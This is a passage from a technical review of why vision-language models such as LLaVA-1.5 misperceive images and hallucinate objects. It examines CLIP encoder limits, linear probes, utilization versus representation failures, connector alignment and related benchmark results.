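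Among the closed models, Bard's scores correlated with CLIP's at 0.79 and Gemini's at 0.72, both slightly higher than InstructBLIP's, while GPT-4V's correlated at 0.31. Tong and colleagues suggest that some of the closed models also suffer from CLIP's limitations, which is possible because their developers may have used a contrastive encoder. But the correlation is as strong for Bard and Gemini, whose encoders are unknown, as for InstructBLIP, which is known to use CLIP, so it is not much use for detecting CLIP's influence. With so few data points, even GPT-4V's lower correlation isn't clearly different from the rest.

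Changing the encoder and checking whether the errors change with it would provide stronger evidence. Tong and colleagues began to do this by mixing DINOv2 features into LLaVA.

### Recent models and simple visual questions

The models in these comparisons date from 2023. Much stronger models have since replaced them, but these still make mistakes on pictures that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses in current models on a set of 2,876 short-answer questions that people can readily answer, with tasks ranging from reading text to following moving objects.

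*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable current models are at elementary tasks. It used 544 prompts, some with images and some with text only, in families of four closely related variants. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks.

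So perception remains a weak point of models far better than LLaVA-1.5. However, the 73% is a share of errors, so it doesn't mean that models misread 73% of images or anything close to that. The share also depends on which tasks the test includes. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five recent models had failed it at least once in four tries. This removed the tasks that all five models had passed every time. If more of those were text tasks, visual tasks would make up a larger share of what was left.

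The test records only the final answer, so a wrong one can't be traced to the vision encoder. A wrong count of steaming coffee mugs might mean that the software shrank the picture until the steam disappeared, that the encoder didn't record the steam, that the connector distorted the encoder's output, or that the language model received the right information and miscounted. Outsiders don't know which encoder most of the leading models use or how it was trained, so they can't compare these errors with those of the encoder alone, the way Tong and colleagues could for LLaVA-1.5.

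The finding about reasoning has at least two possible explanations. The encoder may have dropped the detail, in which case reasoning can't recover it. Or the detail may be in the image vectors, but the language model reasons from its own first description of the picture and never goes back to them. The inconsistency between tries is also ambiguous. When a model answers the same question about the same image correctly once and wrongly the next time, the encoder has normally produced the same vectors both times, and the difference comes from how the language model samples its words. The language model might have good evidence that it sometimes fails to use, or it might have no evidence and be guessing.

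## What can be read from the features CLIP produces

With an open model, researchers can keep the vision encoder fixed and change what comes after it. Li and colleagues, who also trained the version of LLaVA-1.5 that receives only the class token, compared CLIP with three multimodal language models that use its frozen 336-pixel encoder. If CLIP fails a task and a model built on the same encoder passes it, the encoder's features must contain the information the task requires.

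### The same encoder in CLIP and in LLaVA-1.5

The largest difference appeared on What'sUp, a set of 820 photographs of pairs of household objects, such as a mug and a plate. Each pair appears in every arrangement the test asks about, so knowing where mugs usually stand doesn't help. Each test item has two photographs and a caption for each. For example, the mug may be to the left of the plate in one photograph and to the right in the other. A model gets credit only if it picks the right caption for both. CLIP picks the caption with the higher cosine similarity to the photograph. Li and colleagues asked the other models whether the photograph shows what each caption describes, and took the caption with the higher probability of "yes" as the model's choice.

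| Both images matched correctly (%) | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, left or right | 1.9 | 93.2 |
| What'sUp, on or under | 23.3 | 52.4 |
| What'sUp, in front or behind | 7.8 | 52.9 |
| Winoground | 27.8 | 39.8 |
| MMVP | 14.0 | 36.0 |

Random guessing gives 25% in every row. CLIP can score as low as 1.9% because it nearly always prefers the same caption for both photographs, so it gets one right and the other wrong. Its accuracy on single photographs was 49.0%. The other two models with CLIP's encoder matched 95.1% and 96.1% of the left/right pairs.

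LLaVA-1.5's weaker results on the other arrangements are not good evidence that the encoder failed to capture them. When Li and colleagues asked directly whether one object was in front of or behind the other, LLaVA-1.5 got 97.1% of the pairs right, compared with 52.9% under the first method, with identical features. Li and colleagues chose the wording that worked best, but no wording could have produced that score if the encoder hadn't recorded which object was in front.

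The result on MMVP, whose image pairs have nearly identical CLIP embeddings, is less decisive. LLaVA-1.5 did much better than CLIP, so some of the differences between the images survive in the patch tokens, but its score of 36.0% is only 11 points above guessing. That score also isn't comparable with the 24.7% that Tong and colleagues reported, because Li and colleagues turned the questions into captions and corrected some of the labels. The improvement was smaller still on Winoground, where the two captions use the same words in a different order ("some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and the reverse). The comparison therefore shows that the encoder isn't to blame for errors about left and right, but it remains unclear how much of the other visual information its features contain.

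### Class token and patch tokens

LLaVA-1.5 differs from CLIP in its training data, its language model, the vectors it takes from the encoder and how it produces an answer. Li and colleagues changed these factors one or two at a time.

Changing the training data alone did not teach CLIP to tell left from right. After fine-tuning on LLaVA-1.5's data with the image encoder frozen, CLIP still matched only 1.9% of the left/right pairs. Adding hard negatives that swapped "left" for "right" gave 1.0%. Unfreezing the image encoder, tested with SigLIP, didn't help either. These experiments fine-tuned existing models in batches of 512 and trained nothing from scratch, so a much larger training run might still work. About 2% of the examples in LLaVA-1.5's instruction data contain a phrase such as "on the left", which was enough for LLaVA-1.5 to learn the distinction but not for CLIP.

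The patch tokens made the largest difference. A version of LLaVA-1.5 trained with a lightweight fine-tuning method matched 68.9% of the left/right pairs with all the patch tokens, but only 8.7% with the class token alone. The gap was similar for objects in front of or behind each other (72.5% and 12.7%). This is a stronger test of the class token than CLIP's own failure, because the language model could learn to extract left and right from the token, and CLIP's text encoder wasn't used.

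These results limit how far the compression argument applies. According to that argument, contrastive training drops what captions seldom mention. The class token does lose this information, but the patch tokens, which come from the same training, keep it. Contrastive training can therefore compress the one vector that the loss acts on without compressing the vectors that LLaVA-1.5 uses.

Position may be a favourable case, however, because the patch tokens arrive in a fixed order. A language model that can tell which tokens contain the mug and which contain the plate can work out their positions from that order, so the encoder only has to record what is in each patch. In line with this, when Li and colleagues added patch tokens to CLIP and trained a small network to combine them, it matched 9.7% of the left/right pairs, and marking each token's position raised this to 22.3%. Token order does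 not help preserve other details, such as the colour of a cup or the letters on a label.

In the last experiment in the series, Li and colleagues turned LLaVA-1.5 into a contrastive model that represents an image as a single vector and compares it with captions by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. The model matched 95.1% of the left/right pairs when it computed the image's vector with the question included, and none without it. On MMVP, it matched 30.0% with the question and 9.3% without. A model with a single image vector and a contrastive loss can therefore handle spatial relations if it has the question when it computes the vector. CLIP computes its vector without a question, so the same vector has to serve for every possible caption.

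Even CLIP's single vector may hold more information than its matching scores suggest. Koishigarina and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, argue that CLIP behaves like a "bag of words" only when it compares images with text. A bag-of-words model would register red, black, car and ball but not which colour belongs to which object, so it would confuse a red car and black ball with a black car and red ball. Kang and colleagues derived this confusion for an idealised CLIP. Koishigarina and colleagues find that the real CLIP's image and text encoders each keep track of these pairings but are poorly aligned with each other. If so, the real CLIP's confusion comes mostly from comparing images with text, which LLaVA-1.5 never does.

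### Probes on tasks that the models fail

A correct answer from LLaVA-1.5 proves that the encoder recorded the evidence, but a wrong answer could mean either that the encoder missed it or that a later part of the model failed to use it. Probes can help distinguish these cases because they test the encoder's features without using the language model.

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) found that the best models of the time often misjudged very simple drawings. One task was to decide whether two filled circles touch or overlap, and another was to count how many times two bent lines cross (zero, one or two). For two small models, Phi-3.5 (which uses CLIP) and a LLaVA-OneVision model (which uses SigLIP), they also averaged each picture's patch tokens into one vector and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on several thousand labelled examples.

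| Accuracy (%) | Probe on the encoder | Model's answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (CLIP), line crossings | 99.47 | 33.14 | 33.3 |
| Phi-3.5 (CLIP), two circles | 99.82 | 73.21 | 50 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (SigLIP), line crossings | 100 | 37.78 | 33.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (SigLIP), two circles | 100 | 83.63 | 50 |

Phi-3.5 counted crossings no better than chance, although probes trained on its encoder's output separated the three cases almost perfectly. The comparison favors the probes, because each was trained on thousands of examples of one task, while the model had to apply general training to an unusual picture. Probes trained on circles that barely touched or barely missed each other worked at every distance, but probes trained only on clear cases did poorly on close ones. The features contained the necessary information, but Phi-3.5 probably never had the right kind of training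 to use it.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for six tasks that depend on vision more than language, such as judging depth and finding the matching point in a second image. The models often did no better than chance, while direct readouts of their encoders did well. The team then tested three explanations. Probes at every layer of the language model were about as accurate as direct readouts of the encoder, so the information was not lost inside the language model. Training a few extra prompt vectors helped only slightly, so the wording of the question was not the main problem. Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector. The example on the paper's poster uses an encoder from the DINO family, so a language model can evidently fail to use good features whether or not they come from CLIP.

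Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut*, covered more ordinary tasks, and included LLaVA-1.5 itself. They also trained linear probes on averaged features, before and after the connector:

| LLaVA-1.5, 7B: accuracy (%) | Probe on the encoder | Probe after the connector | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 19.9 |
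| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.6 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 |

Guessing gives 6.6% in the first three rows and 25% in the last two. The drop on dog breeds is very large, but part of it comes from not knowing the breeds' names. The probe learned from labelled photographs which features go with which breed, while LLaVA-1.5 had little opportunity to learn this, since only 0.17% of its instruction data concerns dog breeds. In LLaVA-NeXT, increasing the language model from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters raised accuracy on breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, while the probe on the encoder stayed at about 91%.

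For everyday objects, the category closest to object hallucination, the gap between probe and model is under seven points. These questions are about the central object in the picture, which both CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 handle well, and don't test less prominent objects, such as a chair in the corner.

### A probe that did worse than the model

In the last row of the table, the model beats the probe. Chandhok and colleagues take the probe's 50.2% as a sign that CLIP loses information about spatial arrangement, and agree with Tong and colleagues that the encoder is at fault here. They suggest that LLaVA-1.5 makes up for some of the loss because about 35% of its instruction data concerns spatial arrangement.

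The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.0% of the questions correctly. It wasn't just guessing likely arrangements, because Vicuna scored only 25.6% on the same questions without the pictures. The encoder's output must therefore have contained enough information to allow at least LLaVA-1.5's score, since no later training can restore what the encoder lost about a particular picture. Chandhok and colleagues' probe probably fell short because they averaged the patch tokens, which discards their order. Li and colleagues' results on left and right also favour this explanation.

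In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) found that probes can read direction from the features of CLIP and four other encoders. Their pictures show the same pattern of dots in red and in blue, with one set shifted, stretched or rotated. A typical question asks which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones. There are no objects to recognise, so expectations about familiar scenes can't supply the answer. A linear probe on each encoder's best layer identified the direction 83% to 85% of the time. Four open multimodal language models averaged between 47% and 52%, close to guessing.

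Gazak and colleagues found that a probe at the position where the language model produces its answer could tell left from right with 80% to 86% accuracy, through the last layer. When a model answered wrongly, the correct word was typically its second choice. The language models could also do the reasoning. LLaVA-NeXT, which uses CLIP, named the correct direction 41% of the time from pictures of dots along a line, and 85% of the time when it received the dots' coordinates as text.

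Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples then raised the four models' accuracy by 25 to 35 points, while the accuracy of probes on the encoder changed by less than one point. Fine-tuning only the vision encoder left three of the four at chance. Nearly all the gain came from the language model's layers before the last few. These results are among the clearest evidence of utilization failures, and they show that training can reduce them. Three stronger closed models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored 77% to 83% without special training. People scored 84% to 94% on seven of the eight kinds of question.

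Probes identified shifts and stretches 97% to 100% of the time, but rotations only 57% to 78%, a difference the average doesn't show. After training on 1,000 rotation examples, Qwen2.5-VL still scored 51%, no better than guessing. We would expect both weak features and no gain from training if the encoder represented rotation poorly, although a longer training run might have given a different result. Qwen2.5-VL has its own vision encoder, so this doesn't implicate CLIP in particular.

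### Estimating the share of errors that are utilization failures

Comparing a probe's average accuracy with a model's doesn't reveal the cause of any single error. *Encoded but Unused*, which introduced the terms representation failure and utilization failure, estimates how often each occurs. Let $\phi = 1$ if the model's internal vectors contain enough evidence for the right answer, and $\phi = 0$ if they don't. The quantity of interest is the share of errors for which the evidence was there:

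$$\mu = P(\phi = 1 \mid \text{the model answered wrongly})$$

Nobody can observe $\phi$ directly, so the method, VELens, uses a probe instead. The test uses 6,074 photographs of cluttered scenes from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset in which people marked objects and listed their properties. Each multiple-choice question asks for the colour, material or shape of one object. The models tested are LLaVA-1.6-7B, which uses CLIP, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

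At every layer of the language model, VELens multiplies each patch token's vector by the matrix that the model normally uses to choose its next word. This ranks the whole vocabulary by how well each word fits that patch. Suppose the right answer is "yellow". The ten other colours, each in four spellings that differ in capitals and spacing, make 40 competing entries. If the best-ranked spelling of "yellow" comes ahead of 36 of them, the patch gets a score of 0.9 for yellow. VELens averages the scores over the patches inside the object's outline, which gives one number per layer. A logistic regression trained on the human labels turns these numbers into a yes or no.

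A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. The most accurate version measures attention between the object's name in the question and the image patches inside the object's outline. Attention is the mechanism by which one token takes in information from others. An error counts as a utilization failure only if both probes detect evidence. Together, the probes separated true attributes from false ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

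The probes detected the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. But a probe can miss evidence that is present or report evidence that is not. To allow for this, *Encoded but Unused* derives bounds from altered versions of each picture. In $X_-$, random noise partly covers the object. In $X_+$, everything except the object is blurred. If $M = 1$ means that the probes detect evidence for the right answer, and all probabilities refer to pictures on which the model originally erred, then

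$$1 - \frac{P(M(X)=0)}{P(M(X_-)=0)} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{P(M(X)=1)}{P(M(X_+)=1)}$$

The lower bound follows in two steps. Errors with no detected evidence include all those where the evidence is missing and the probes correctly find nothing, so

$$P(M(X)=0) \ge P(M(X)=0 \mid \phi=0)\,(1-\mu)$$

The paper then assumes that when evidence is missing, the probes detect nothing at least as often as they do on the noisy pictures. Replacing $P(M(X)=0 \mid \phi=0)$ with $P(M(X_-)=0)$ and rearranging gives the bound. The same argument applied to detections gives the upper bound.

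For LLaVA-1.6, the probes found nothing in 15.6% of errors. The published lower bound of 77.5% implies that they found nothing in about 69.3% of the noisy versions:

$$1 - \frac{0.156}{0.693} \approx 0.775$$

With the surroundings blurred, they detected evidence 88.8% of the time, so the upper bound is about 0.844/0.888, or 95%. For Qwen2.5-VL the lower bound is 61.0%.

The assumption behind the lower bound could fail. Noise damages everything about the object, including what it is. But in a natural representation failure, the vectors might still identify a banana after losing its colour, and the language model might then rank "yellow" highly because bananas are usually yellow. The probes would then report evidence that didn't come from the picture. If this happened so often that the probes found nothing in only 40% of the cases where evidence was missing, the lower bound would fall to 1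 − 0.156/0.40, or 61%. It would fall below half only if the probes reported evidence in more than 69% of those cases. The conclusion that most of LLaVA-1.6's errors on this test are utilization failures is therefore fairly robust to this problem.

The labels are a more serious concern because the study merged many descriptions to keep the lists of options short. "Beige" became white, "off white" became gray, and "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" both became triangular. If a model calls an octagonal sign round, the study records an error. The probe learned from the same merged labels, so it may well detect "triangular" in the sign's patches, and the study would then count the error as a utilization failure. LLaVA-1.6 answered 39.2% of the questions incorrectly, which seems high for colours, materials and simple shapes, so some of these errors may be disagreements over labels.

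A further experiment gives the classification some independent support. Increasing the attention from words to the patches inside the object's outline, by a factor of about seven before rescaling, corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had detected evidence and, as expected, fewer of the others (12%). It also made just under 5% of the previously correct answers wrong. About three-quarters of the supposed utilization failures remained, so increasing attention to the right place is often not enough. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, also improved the answers of LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training, by masking attention to highlight the regions with the evidence.

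The figures measure the vision encoder less directly than the terms suggest. VELens takes its vectors from after the connector, so the connector, rather than CLIP, may have caused some of the 15.6% of errors without detected evidence. But the language model has also processed the vectors by then, which could make CLIP look better than it is.

### Limits of probing

A model can't always use the information that a probe can extract from it. *Seen but Unsaid* tested this by editing a model's vectors. Qwen3-VL-8B had to match a squiggle in one image with its copy in another, and chose correctly 41% of the time. A probe at the position where the model produces its answer was right 64% of the time. Removing the part of the vector that the probe relied on, or making it two or four times as strong, changed the model's accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. The model had computed something close to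 the right answer, but this had no effect on its output. "Encoded but unused" is an accurate description here, but it doesn't follow that a small adjustment would get the model to use the evidence.

The same gap did not appear with photographs. When Qwen3-VL-8B and two other models had to find matching points in real images, the probe at the answer position did at most 2.6 points better than the models' own answers after a correction for output bias. When the task was to match parts of different objects of the same kind, the evidence was in the patch tokens but never reached the answer position. Results from squiggles and dots may therefore overstate how often the right answer can be read at the answer position when the model gives a wrong one.

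A high score can also reflect how easy a property is to compute from the pixels. Comparing the marked regions of the two squiggle images directly was 100% accurate, but only because the shapes were exact copies. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), a linear probe predicted how far a textured surface slants away from the viewer. It explained 3.1% of the variation when it used the raw patches, and 99.2% after the first of the 32 layers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's encoder. A property this easy to read after one layer is a weak test of what the encoder's training preserved. The circles and crossing lines may be similarly easy to read. Chandhok and colleagues shuffled the labels as a check, which can reveal that a probe has memorised its examples, but not that it relies on an easy cue.

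Probes inside the language model may also read vectors that the language model has already improved. *Encoded but Unused* points out that the patch tokens come before the question in the sequence, so the question can't influence them, but the language model's general knowledge still can. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) tested three models built on CLIP by disabling parts of self-attention, the mechanism that lets tokens exchange information. CLIP's features already offered semantic information that the language model could use directly, and when they contained less context from the rest of the image, the language model could largely make up for it. Some of this compensation is legitimate, because combining evidence from several patches adds nothing that the encoder didn't supply. But if the language model fills in an object's typical colour, it is guessing,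 and VELens can't distinguish that guess from evidence. Testing VELens on objects with unusual colours, such as a blue banana, would help.

Most importantly for hallucination, almost all of these studies use questions about objects that are present. The model has to name a breed, count circles or report a colour, and the probe tests for positive evidence of the right answer. When LLaVA-1.5 reports a chair in a kitchen without one, the right answer is no, and the evidence for it is that none of the 576 patches contains part of a chair. *Encoded but Unused* outlines how VELens could handle questions about presence, by ranking the object's name across the whole image and training on labels for what each image contains, but doesn't test this approach.

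A direct test would be to train a chair detector on CLIP's patch tokens and apply it to the photographs in POPE's adversarial setting where LLaVA-1.5 wrongly says there is a chair. If the detector correctly found no chair, those errors would be utilization failures. If it made the same mistakes as LLaVA-1.5, the encoder would be a more likely cause.

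## The connector: is visual information lost or badly aligned?

In LLaVA-1.5, all visual information reaches the language model through the connector, a network of about 21 million parameters in the 7B version. The connector may destroy a detail, or pass it on in a form that the language model can't use without more training. Papers often call both problems poor alignment, but the term fits only the second.

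### Two meanings of alignment

"Alignment" can also refer to CLIP's own space, where the modality gap separates image embeddings from text embeddings. LLaVA-1.5 uses neither set of embeddings, so this gap has little direct bearing on it.

Even if the patch tokens had a similar offset, it would do little harm. Suppose every patch token $v$ carries the same extra vector $g$. The connector's first layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant $b$:

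$$W(v + g) + b = Wv + (b + Wg)$$

Training can cancel the offset by adjusting $b$. A gap may even be a good sign, because Almudévar and colleagues attribute it to information that the image encoder keeps and the captions lack.

The case against CLIP depends on the claim that the connector's outputs contain the visual evidence in a form the language model can't use. Researchers often test this by measuring how far the outputs lie from the language model's word vectors, but that is different from measuring whether the model can use them.

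### Testing LLaVA's parts one at a time

Jing, Chen and colleagues tested the language model, encoder and connector separately in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. To test the language model, they replaced each picture with a text list of the objects in it, taken from COCO's labels, and asked POPE's questions. They also wrote yes/no questions about attributes and relations using labels from Visual Genome, another image collection, and for these questions the text also listed the attributes and relations.

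| Accuracy (%) | POPE random | POPE popular | POPE adversarial | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, with the image | 87.4 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 64.7 | 67.6 |
| Its language model, with the text list | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 68.3 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, with the image | 91.3 | 88.3 | 84.3 | 56.0 | 56.4 |
| Its language model, with the text list | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 75.4 | 84.3 |
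| CLIP alone | 83.3 | 87.3 | 86.0 | 61.6 | 60.2 |

Jing and colleagues conclude that the language model is faithful when it has the right information, so the encoder or connector must be the main cause of hallucination. But with the text list, the model only has to check whether the word "chair" appears. The test shows that the model doesn't report a chair when a plain list omits one, but not how it handles 576 image vectors, none of which states that there is no chair. A language model that reads text well and image vectors badly would get the same scores even with a perfect encoder.

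The other two columns don't fit the conclusion well. Given the facts as text, the 7B model still got about a third of these questions wrong, and it did worse on relations than it had with the image.

CLIP's scores aren't directly comparable with LLaVA's, because CLIP only had to choose between a true and a false sentence, which is easier than judging one object at a time. Under the standard statistical model of such tests, with normally distributed noise and no bias towards yes or no, 86.0% on CLIP's task corresponds to about 78% on LLaVA's. So LLaVA probably gets more information from the encoder than CLIP's own matching does, even on the adversarial questions, where CLIP's raw score is higher than the 13B model's. CLIP also did worst in the random setting, where LLaVA does best. We would expect both to do worst in the same setting if whatever limits CLIP's matching also caused LLaVA's errors.

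One study trained linear probes on LLaVA-13B's features before and after the connector. Accuracy fell from 96.27% to 96.15% on CIFAR10, from 81.78% to 81.02% on CIFAR100, and from 71.97% to 70.83% on ImageNet. The study takes this as evidence that the connector preserves visual information, and so looks for the connector's fault in alignment.

### Low similarity does not mean unreadable

The connector's outputs barely resemble the word vectors of a caption for the same image, which is evidence of misalignment. Their cosine similarity was 0.03 or 0.04 for short captions, and 0.05 or 0.06 for descriptions averaging 223 tokens. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that even the closest word had a similarity of only about 0.1 for most patches.

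Each layer of a language model, however, multiplies the incoming vectors by learned matrices rather than comparing them with word vectors. Suppose the word "chair" has the vector (1, 0) and the connector turns a patch showing a chair into (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is zero, but a layer that adds the two numbers in each vector gets 1 for both and can treat them alike. With 4,096 numbers per vector, the vectors for pictures and words can easily point in different directions and still have the same effect on the answer.

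In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared visual tokens with the vectors that a language model computes for words in the context of a sentence, instead of with plain word vectors. They took these contextual vectors from about 3 million captions. To test the method, they trained connectors between three encoders and three language models, with everything else frozen, and added six existing multimodal models, including LLaVA-1.5. For each visual token they found the five nearest contextual vectors, and GPT-5 judged whether any of the corresponding words fitted the picture. Averaged over the 15 models and their layers, 68% of visual tokens had a fitting word, compared with 32% using plain word vectors and 24% using the language model's output matrix, which VELens uses.

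Visual tokens entering the language model mostly resembled text vectors from its middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16. Their similarity to word vectors may therefore be low partly because researchers compared them with the wrong layer. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that some connector outputs need little or no further translation, while *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that visual vectors change relatively little through the early and middle layers and probably become usable only at a later transition. Both findings could be true if the model can't use vectors that already have a middle-layer form until they reach the layers that work with that form.

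The 68% measures whether visual tokens carry language-like content, but not whether that content is accurate. GPT-5 accepted words for things elsewhere in the image and words that were only conceptually related to it. It might accept "chair" for a patch of tabletop in a kitchen without chairs. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied whether the words they find affect the multimodal model's output.

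Some evidence links alignment to hallucination directly. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) found that image vectors and word vectors stay in separate narrow cones inside the language model, so each kind points in roughly its own direction. In a LLaVA-1.5 variant with a frozen language model, the similarity between the two was about 0.15 in the vectors passed from layer to layer, but reached 0.58 inside the layers. Across training checkpoints and variants of LLaVA-1.5, higher similarity correlated with less hallucination on POPE and COCO. Shukor and Cord conclude that misalignment is the main cause of hallucination. But training improves many things at once, so checkpoints could show this correlation even if similarity had no effect on hallucination.

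Jing and colleagues tried changing the alignment by adding a contrastive loss that pulled the connector's outputs towards the matching caption's word vectors. They tested three versions of this loss.

| POPE accuracy (%) | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 87.4 | 86.6 | 85.1 |
| Extra loss with a learned weight | 88.2 | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| Extra loss with a fixed weight | 88.0 | 86.7 | 84.5 |
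| Extra loss in a training stage of its own | 88.6 | 87.3 | 84.6 |

Accuracy rose by about a point at most, and in the adversarial setting it fell every time. The researchers concede that object hallucination may not be directly related to alignment. Instruction tuning came afterwards and could have undone part of the change. But the extra loss evidently had a lasting effect outside object hallucination, since the same three models improved from 78.4% to about 84% on questions that require knowledge of named entities, such as people and famous buildings.

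### How much the connector destroys

The shape of LLaVA's connector doesn't force it to discard information. In the 7B version, it turns each patch token's 1,024 numbers into 4,096. Jing and colleagues' probes tested whether it discards information anyway, but only by classifying the main object, which is an easy task. Similar probes by Chandhok and colleagues scored 3 to 5 points lower after the connector than before it on dog breeds and bird species, which depend on finer detail.

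In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) probed for properties that captions seldom state: the number of objects in a COCO photograph, their average size and how widely they are spread. In two models similar to LLaVA, probe accuracy after the connector was within two points of accuracy before it, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, report much larger losses. They listed each image's nearest neighbours in a collection, first by the encoder's vectors and then by the connector's outputs, and counted how many were on both lists. The overlap was at most 61.6% for LLaVA and only about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL. But a connector can rearrange neighbours without losing information, by stretching some directions more than others. In searches for birds of the same species, Qwen2.5-VL's connector even raised the share with a match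 among the first five results from 11.7% to 26.4%, while LLaVA's lowered it from 21.8% to 17.2%.

Li and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's patch tokens from the connector's outputs. On COCO, the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. The vectors had been standardised, so if these are average squared errors per number, the network recovered about 91% of the variation for LLaVA, but for Qwen2.5-VL it did no better than always predicting the average vector. The Qwen2.5-VL result is more likely to be a failure of the reconstruction network than a sign that the connector destroyed everything, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell the two apart. They used a simple network for LLaVA and transformers for the other models. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA with the same connector, the error on one dataset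 rose from 0.050 to 0.237.

Within LLaVA, images with larger reconstruction errors got slightly worse captions, with a rank correlation of about −0.08 on COCO. In the clearest example, LLaVA was asked for the fifth number in a photographed row. It answered 18 instead of 8, and patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the largest reconstruction errors. Across a set of photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, larger reconstruction errors in the patches relevant to a question also went with more wrong answers. The connector may have lost what LLaVA needed in these cases, or cluttered and unusual patches may be hard both to reconstruct and to interpret. Caption quality and question accuracy are indirect measures of hallucination, since a model can do badly on both by leaving things out.

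Some visual information may never reach the connector. LLaVA's connector receives the output of a single late encoder layer. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *TGIF* that hallucination depends strongly on which encoder layers supply the language model's features, and that no single layer is best for every question. Their method weights the layers according to the question and leaves the encoder unchanged. If a detail is present in an earlier CLIP layer but faint or missing in the one LLaVA uses, the problem is the choice of layer, and a new encoder may be unnecessary.

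### When a detector is right and the model is wrong

Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Tokens*, asked whether the encoder or the connector is the main cause of object hallucination. They used MiniGPT-v2, whose encoder is also a vision transformer. They attached a pre-trained object-detection network to the encoder and compared the network's detections with MiniGPT-v2's answers to 3,000 POPE questions.

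| | Model answered correctly | Model answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Detector correct | 2,396 | 308 |
| Detector wrong | 105 | 191 |

The detector was correct for 308 of the 499 wrong answers, or 62%. The paper reports 74.58% because it divides 308 by 413, a total that includes the 105 correct answers and omits 191 wrong ones. Even at 62%, the encoder seems to have recorded the needed evidence in most of these cases. Shang and colleagues conclude that the connector fails to pass it on properly. But the language model also comes after the encoder, and this test can't distinguish a failure in the connector from one in the language model.

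They also count a missed object as a hallucination, though the strict definition of object hallucination excludes misses. Based on the published precision and recall, MiniGPT-v2 missed about 347 objects and invented about 153, so at least half of the 308 cases must be misses.

As a remedy, they put the detector's list of objects and their positions into the prompt. A further version, PATCH, also adds 20 trained input vectors to help the model use the list.

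| Errors on 3,000 questions, calculated from precision and recall | Missed objects | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2 | 347 | 153 |
| MiniGPT-v2 with the detector's list | 158 | 179 |
| MiniGPT-v2 with PATCH | 174 | 125 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 312 | 133 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with the detector's list | 173 | 129 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with PATCH | 164 | 130 |

The list roughly halved the number of missed objects. It hardly changed how many objects LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated, and MiniGPT-v2 hallucinated more with the list. The detector's false positives may account for some of these hallucinations. In the comparison with MiniGPT-v2, the detector was right on 90.1% of the questions, and with PATCH the two models scored 90.0% and 90.2%. They could have reached that level just by repeating the detector's answers. Like the results with Jing and colleagues' text lists, the improvement shows that the models can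 use written information about the image, but it doesn't show that they got better at reading the image vectors.

### A language model as a mismatched decoder

Billa offers a theory of how evidence can be present but unusable. In communication theory, a mismatched decoder is one that was built for one kind of signal and receives another. A language model trained mostly on text is in this position when it receives image vectors. Let $q(y \mid z, c)$ be the probability it gives to the answer $y$, given the image vectors $z$ and the question $c$. The information it can extract is then roughly

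$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid z, c)}{\mathbb{E}_{z'}\, q(y \mid z', c)}\right]$$

where $z'$ comes from a randomly chosen picture. Suppose the model is asked about a chair and gives "no" a probability of 0.8 for the kitchen without one, but 0.4 on average for other pictures. It has extracted one bit from the image. If it gives "no" a probability of 0.8 whatever the picture, it has extracted nothing, even if a probe could tell from $z$ that there is no chair. This follows Billa's explanation in words. The formula in the paper draws $z'$ only from cases with the same answer, and the result could then never be above zero.

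Billa derives a limit on how much usable information the mismatch can cost:

$$\text{loss} \le \left(1 + e^{LD}\right) L\,W$$

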